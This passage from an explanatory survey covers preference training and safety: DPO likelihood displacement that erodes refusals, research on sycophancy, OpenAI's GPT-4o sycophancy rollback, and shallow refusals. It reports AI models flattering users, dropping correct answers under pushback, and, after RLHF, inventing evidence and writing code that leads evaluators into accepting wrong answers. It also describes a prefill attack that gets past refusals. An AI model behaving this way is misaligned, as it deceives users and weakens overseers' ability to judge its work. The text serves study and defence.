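Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples, many tokens per reply, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with a single prompt and single-token replies. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of answers.

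| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in preferred answer's probability | Contrary answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

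When the two answers were opposites, the probability mostly went to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" with a space in front, which is a separate token. When the two were close in meaning, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two steps of training, and the model often recovered. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front. In Llama, "Sure" ended up more likely than at the start. In Gemma, words meaning yes were among the biggest gainers in at most three of the ten runs. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of what it is being taught, but in these runs the reversal was usually brief.

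IPO produced the effect too, so the choice of loss doesn't explain it. Without the SFT stage, preferred answers still lost probability in all three models, but only Gemma shifted towards an opposite answer.

### Why similar replies cause trouble

To choose the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a list, called its unembedding. The model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products to get the token's score. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

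With one-token replies, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Any other token whose unembedding points that way gains too. Suppose the first number in each list measures how negative a word is, and the second how ordinary it is as an answer. "No" is (1, 1), "Yes" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (2, −1), so "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Moving the hidden embedding by half of that has these effects:

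| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| Yes | +1.5 | 30% | 57% |
| Never | −2.0 | 10% | 0.6% |

This step greatly improved DPO's objective by raising "No" from 6 to 73 times as likely as "Never". But the subtraction removed the negative meaning that the two words share, and what was left made "Yes" more likely.

For longer replies, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up those of the preferred reply to get H_w and those of the rejected reply to get H_l, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

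CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If H_w is (3, 1), a rejected reply with H_l at (3, 2) gives a score of 1, and one at (−1, 2) gives −11. Their theory predicts that pairs with higher scores will cause larger falls in the preferred reply's probability. It describes only the change at one instant of training, and it treats the embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, so it needed testing on real models.

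The CHES score predicted displacement well in those tests. The researchers took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of CHES score and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, the preferred replies' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, did not predict displacement.

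CHES scores also tend to be higher for pairs with a longer rejected reply, so the researchers used a version for the safety experiments that averages the embeddings over each reply instead of adding them up.

### When both replies are refusals

Safety data can easily fill up with pairs of similar responses. A chatbot that has already had some safety training will often refuse a dangerous request twice, and the labeller then has to choose one refusal over the other. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, 81% of the pairs it writes for that request will be two refusals. Iterative DPO could therefore run into this problem more often as the model gets safer.

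Razin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two replies to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other replies, and a reward model ranked the replies when both had the same label. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts, with β set to 0.1.

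Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Before training, Llama had twice refused to write an email persuading retired women to join a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

Refusals fell about as much when the researchers trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, so the drop did not require pairs in which both replies complied, though those could have taught the models to comply well. Breaking ties at random also made little difference. Two refusals share most of their meaning and often much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one probably makes refusing in general less likely.

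### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which mostly removed pairs in which both replies refused or both complied. The other was to add an SFT term for the preferred reply, as Meta did for Llama 3.

They also trained on "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The replies came from a varied set of other models, and people labelled them. The middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of the preferred replies.

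| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusals the most, even though the preferred replies still became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. The SFT term stopped the displacement but raised refusals less. A falling log-probability may therefore indicate a problem, but confirming it requires checking the model's actual replies.

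The filter's success also comes from very little data. Five percent of about 370 training pairs is about 18, which fits in one batch of 32. A single pass would therefore have been one update, compared with about a dozen on the full data. Some of the benefit may have come from training less, although that can't explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and keeping more brought the original problem back.

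Other features of the experiment may have made the damage worse than usual. From five learning rates, the researchers used the largest one that still reduced the loss, and a lower rate might have done less harm. Both models were small. All the prompts came from one test set of unsafe requests, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the filtered models also refused harmless requests. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following.

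However, the main finding fits other evidence. In Xu and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments, removing pairs in which both replies were safe or both were unsafe also made DPO-trained models much safer. Most of the experiments in which DPO made models much safer paired a safe reply with an unsafe one.

### Other causes and a newer loss

Besides similar pairs, researchers have proposed interference between pairs as a cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related replies in other pairs. In refusal data, a stock apology may be the preferred reply to one prompt and the rejected reply to another, so the updates would work against each other.

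*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" late in DPO training. Once the rejected reply is very unlikely, lowering its probability further also lowers that of most other replies, including the preferred one. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that also take images, this happens when the rejected reply is an "easy negative", one that the model already easily ranks below the preferred reply. This complicates the advice to pair very different replies, because an obviously terrible rejected reply would avoid the problem of two similar refusals but might cause squeezing instead.

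Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. Let t be a reply's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Each reply contributes t ln t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. The value of t ln t is zero when t is 1 and lowest, at about −0.37, when t is about 0.37. Summed over every possible reply, the contributions can't fall below zero, because any probability taken from some replies goes to others. But DPO trains only on the replies in the dataset, and the researchers prove that its loss also matches an objective whose penalty counts only those replies. If some reply outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective cuts the replies in the pair to about 37% of their reference probability or less.

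Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (ln t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1. In effect, every reply gets its own β, and if a preferred reply's probability halves, its β doubles. They compared it with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

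GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass through the training data and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO stayed at about 51% throughout, so it prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model. These tests covered summaries and general chat, and nobody has shown that SquaredPO prevents a loss of refusals.

Researchers are still proposing remedies for displacement, such as Suan's drift term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue, and uses ambiguous pairs as rough evidence of which direction is better instead of training on them directly.

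### Overfitting to unbalanced safety pairs

Training a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies has a different risk. The model may learn those particular replies and still give unsafe answers to new prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this happens when the model connects one reply in a pair with the prompt much more easily than the other.

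They measure this connection with mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. If the uncertainty is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, the mutual information is 0.8. Mutual information tended to be higher for the safe reply when the request was unsafe, and for the rejected reply when the request was ordinary.

To see whether the imbalance matters, they took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. They split the pairs at the median gap in mutual information and ran DPO on each half. Training on the unbalanced half produced larger margins between preferred and rejected replies, but the resulting models were less safe. For Mistral 7B, the difference was 1.28 points on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's dangerous requests. These differences are small,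 and the two halves may have differed in other ways, such as reply length.

B-DPO weights the preferred and rejected replies' parts of the DPO margin separately, giving the lower weight to the reply with more mutual information. If the preferred reply has twice as much as the rejected one, its weight is about 0.52 and the rejected reply's is about 1.48. A second factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in ordinary DPO.

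The table gives the percentage of safe replies to plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and to requests with an attack string attached. The attack strings come from GCG, which automatically searches for text that gets a model to comply.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Plain requests | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | GCG attack | 97.4 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
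| Mistral 7B | Plain requests | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B | GCG attack | 77.0 | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | Plain requests | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG attack | 75.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

Ordinary DPO made all three models safer on plain requests but made two of them easier to attack. B-DPO did better than DPO in every row, and its scores on mathematics and factual questions stayed close to DPO's.

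B-DPO's gains are less certain than they look. The GCG test used only 25 prompts. The largest gain on plain requests was for Qwen2 on StrongREJECT, the same model and benchmark the researchers used to compare settings for the strength of the weighting. They used only the dangerous half of XSTest, so those results don't show whether B-DPO also refuses harmless requests more often.

B-DPO's weights could even encourage likelihood displacement. For unsafe requests, the safe reply usually has more mutual information, so B-DPO puts more weight on lowering the unsafe reply's probability and less on raising the safe reply's. The main results don't include the preferred replies' log-probabilities, which would show whether this happened.

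### Checks during DPO training

Developers can catch much of this early by recording the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected replies separately, on both training and held-out pairs. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens keeps long replies from dominating the average. If both averages are falling, the next step is to generate replies to the same prompts and read them to see whether the probability has moved to other good refusals or to harmful answers. These checks make sense during the first pass through the training data because, in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, nearly every preferred reply whose log-probability had begun to fall became even less likely as training continued.

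Before training, developers can look for pairs that differ too little. A classifier that labels each reply as a refusal or not will find pairs in which both replies are refusals. Developers can also compute CHES scores by running the model over the data once, without training it. *Patching LLM Like Software* describes a simple filter that keeps a pair only if the two replies' risk scores differ by a minimum amount and the preferred reply is itself safe enough. Where many prompts have two refusals, developers can keep those prompts by replacing the rejected refusal with a harmful answer from another model. Refusals did not fall with Razin and colleagues' gold pairs, which had this kind of contrast.

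Developers also need to measure how often the model refuses held-out dangerous prompts, and harmless prompts that look dangerous, before training and at every saved checkpoint. Razin and colleagues held out about 65 prompts, which was enough to detect a 40-point drop in the refusal rate. But with so few prompts, chance alone can easily move the rate by 10 points, so detecting a smaller drop takes several hundred prompts.

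## When people prefer wrong or flattering answers

Better preference pairs or a different loss can prevent likelihood displacement, but neither helps when the judges preferred the worse reply. If judges favor a reply because they overlooked an error or because it agrees with the user, training on their preferences with PPO, DPO or any other method will make the model write more replies like it. Most of the research on this problem concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

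### How judges treat agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

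To see whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted which reply people had chosen 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

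Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 replies, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

They applied it to three datasets: HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (whose annotators came from five countries). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

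| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both replies agreed with the user equally. In HH, people favoured agreement much more when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its visitors favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. Training on votes from the same website also made models much less safe in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

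Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. They did not train any models on these comparisons, so they could not test this.

Judges also have trouble when a false answer is well written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive replies that endorsed them, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts for each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these replies to a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but the false replies still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

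Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging someone else's question, and a user who already believes the misconception may be easier to persuade with an answer that confirms it.

### How a small bias grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training turns a bias in the comparisons into a larger bias in the model. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

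As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when

average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies > average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies

with each average weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and judges prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 55% of the time. If all the agreeing replies are equally good, and so are all the corrections, the Bradley–Terry model gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

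| Policy | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% |
| β = 1 | 34% |
| β = 0.1 | 76% |
| β = 0.05 | 96% |

The judges are almost evenly split, but a policy with a weak KL penalty agrees with the false belief nearly every time. The effect is much smaller if the reference model rarely agrees with it. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the policy agrees 7% of the time at a β of 0.1.

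When β is large, the condition reduces to whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward. When β is small, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth flatters the user well enough to score 3. Training with β = 2 lowers agreement to 45%, but training with β = 0.5 raises it to 85%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

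The reward advantage comes entirely from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits judges' choices, the average advantage equals the average log odds that they prefer the agreeing reply. One-sided verdicts count heavily in this average. For example, if 90% of agreeing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% each win 1% of the time, agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons but have a lower average score. If judges firmly reject the most blatant flattery, this can therefore offset their mild preference for other agreeing replies, at least when β is large.

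Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena collects its votes this way.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of several thousand prompts, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

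The 30% to 40% figure is approximate. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of reply, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, including one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### A correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

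corrected reward = r − λA

where A is 1 for an agreeing reply to such a prompt and 0 otherwise. The right size for the penalty is

λ = β × ln( average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies / average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies )

or zero if that is negative. In the example with judges split 55 to 45, λ is 0.2 and the trained policy agrees 30% of the time, just as the reference model did. The researchers prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It keeps as much as possible of what preference training taught, but it leaves whatever sycophancy the reference model already had.

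The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement, even when a reply only hints at it, and a way to tell which beliefs are false. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors, much as it exploits a reward model's. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers derived a version with one λ for all prompts. They did not train a model with either version.

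The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and reward overoptimisation could change the result. Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat users' mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, these mistakes were repeated less often.

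Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. Sycophancy can also increase without biased human judges, as it did in Olmo 3 after DPO on preference pairs that no person had judged.

### Convincing without being correct

Models can also win a judge's approval without flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary PPO training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

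In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after PPO.

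The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
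|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In all three cases, the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

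Evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The reading model invented evidence or quoted selectively, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

These conditions made people easy to mislead. Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of that length, and the programming reward, by design, did not penalize most errors. A careful expert might be fooled less often, but the results show that a rise in human approval can be worthless as evidence of a better model, even when nobody designed the training to deceive.

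Automatic detection failed too. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and it did no better than chance. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy appeared on a much larger scale when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said this could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

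OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

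Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

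The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because, like the new reward signal, it relied heavily on whether people liked the replies. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials have positive results.

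OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points with no further training, so better preference data would not remove every cause of sycophancy.

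### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to more than the quality of the judgements, rejecting the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. It also disputes that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning an AI system with people's preferences is enough to make it behave safely and according to their values.

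Research on personal advice supports part of this objection. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which sycophantic advice left people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They still rated the sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. A thumbs-up here accurately records what the user prefers, so collecting more of them would not fix the problem. Some of the harm also falls on other people, who do not rate the advice.

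As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Similarly, we expect doctors to follow professional standards even when a patient would prefer different advice.

Supporters of preference training can accept much of this criticism and keep the method, because a comparison need not record what the judge personally likes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves prefer to treat labellers' comparisons as judgements of whether a reply meets certain standards in a particular context. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, had instructions on what to prioritise. Developers can give judges better rules, evidence for checking claims, and help finding errors.

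This is a good reply to the complaint that judges reward flattery, but it answers the wider objection less completely. Someone still has to decide which standards the judges apply, and a company can do that without negotiating with anyone. The collected data also continues to reflect those standards even if people's views change.

### What better judging has fixed

The clearest improvements so far come from changing how reward models score replies. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation their reward model scored, and the replies it chose were less sycophantic than those it chose without the request. They also simulated a perfect reward model, which always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones. Each reward model picked from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the original reward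 model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, and the perfect one about 25%. The perfect one failed only when none of the replies was truthful.

Many personal questions have no correct answer to check against. For these, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model consider the other people involved. If a user asks whether to let AI write their reviews for a conference, the model might identify the papers' authors, the conference official in charge of the reviews, and the user's partner. It then judges whether each of them, and the user, could accept each of ten possible replies. The researchers trained the model on pairs in which a reply that everyone accepts is preferred to one that anyone vetoes, using a version of DPO that includes an SFT term.

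| Measure of sycophancy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice questions | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Clears a user whom Reddit's top-rated reply blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each tells its own version of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These are large improvements, but the first two rows include only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the user's action. On the statements about causing harm, Qwen3-8B took an explicit position in 16% of replies before training and 86% afterwards. Much of the improvement in the first row may therefore come from more criticism, with a smaller fall in the number of endorsements.

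The trained model also more often blamed users whom Redditors had judged not at fault. Some models began to answer as if they were one of the people in the conflict, describing their own hurt feelings, until an extra round of training stopped this.

Training a model to stay neutral worked less well. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the neutral model told him his feelings were valid and did not address what he had done.

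Written rules can introduce sycophancy as well as remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on rules for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rules for comparison. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause it. Rules for 20 randomly chosen qualities sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Developers who use rule-based training therefore need to test what their rules reward.

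There is less evidence about helping human judges. Sharma and colleagues recommend moving beyond unaided, non-expert ratings, but they did not train a model on ratings from people who had help. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, giving judges more time was not enough. The task-specific reward model was trained on data from people who had no time limit, yet using it to train the language model barely improved correctness and produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors.

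## Testing whether a preference-trained model is safe

Because "safe" covers several properties, a claim that preference training made a model safer needs a separate test for each one.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five kinds of behaviour before SFT, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. They first applied SFT to each model, using the preferred replies from about 100,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset, then trained one copy of each resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. The table averages the changes over all four models and both methods.

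| Behaviour | Test | Overall change | Stage most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a sentence opening | Almost none | Slight rise after SFT, slight fall after PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% | SFT |
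| Truthfulness | Picking the right answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing personal details marked as private | Leakage up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Li and colleagues describe these as effects of RLHF, a term they use to include SFT. Most of the rise in stereotyping and the fall in truthfulness came before PPO or DPO began, so those two methods did less damage than the overall figures suggest. But SFT trained the model to imitate replies that people had preferred, so every stage used the same preference data.

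The toxicity result shows how SFT and preference training can have opposite effects. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO train it on the contrast between the two replies, and the rejected reply is usually the more toxic.

The changes in moral judgement and stereotyping may partly have the same cause. Every action in the moral test was wrong, so the correct answer to "Is this action morally wrong?" was always yes, whereas yes was always the bad answer in the stereotype test. A model that became more likely to say yes would do better on the moral test and worse on the stereotype test, even if its moral judgement had not changed. To explain the stereotyping, Li and colleagues similarly suggest that HH's helpfulness comparisons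 taught the models to agree with users. Including some innocent actions in the moral test would have helped to distinguish better moral judgement from a greater tendency to say yes.

The privacy test is an odd measure of harm. The user gives the model a detail such as a phone number, says that it is private, and then asks for it back. A model that repeats the number has broken an instruction but reveals nothing the user didn't already know.

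Results from small models released in 2023 don't establish how a current model behaves. Li and colleagues didn't test larger models, but they expected similar trends because earlier work had found that larger models were not inherently more trustworthy in these respects. Still, training on a widely used set of preferences made the small models worse on three of five measures, so preference training alone is not a reason to think a model is truthful, unbiased or careful with private information.

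### Counting unsafe replies

The most common test of refusals is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count the unsafe replies. A perfect score is stronger evidence of safety when the list is longer. If a model fails on 1% of such requests, the chance that it handles 300 in a row safely is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a model with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 unsafe replies per million such requests.

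Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will get in use and that the trials are independent. Fifty rewordings of one request are not independent, so they count as closer to one trial than to fifty.

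The sampling temperature also affects the measured rate of unsafe answers. Janiak and colleagues repeated their safety tests at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which makes the choice of tokens more random. On the 1,000 harmful prompts of the DataAdvisor set, the PPO model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, while the DPO model's went from 2.6% to 2.4%. The higher temperature thus nearly eliminated the gap between the two models, even though DPO's rate had been about six times PPO's at the lower temperature.

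Differences this small are also hard to trust when a model judges the replies. Janiak and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts 98.4% of the time, which is enough to distinguish a 40% failure rate from a 10% one. But a 1.6% disagreement rate would mean 16 disputed verdicts in 1,000 replies, and the judge marked only 4 of the PPO model's low-temperature answers as unsafe. The judge model had also written the reference answers for the two unfamiliar prompt sets. People reviewed and corrected those answers, but the judge may still have been biased towards replies that resembled its own. Human reviewers should read the replies when a comparison depends on only a few of them.

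Any count of unsafe replies also needs a matching count of false refusals.

### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

Even 30,000 random trials would reveal little about how well a model resists attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 plainly worded harmful requests, and it produced no harmful replies. When they fixed the first five tokens of each reply to be the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue, 42.1% of the replies were harmful. With 40 fixed tokens, 57.0% were harmful.

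Their explanation is that safety training had mainly changed how replies begin. The model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. To test how much those openings matter, they made the pretrained version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model learns from pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed when it has taught the model little more than how to begin a reply.

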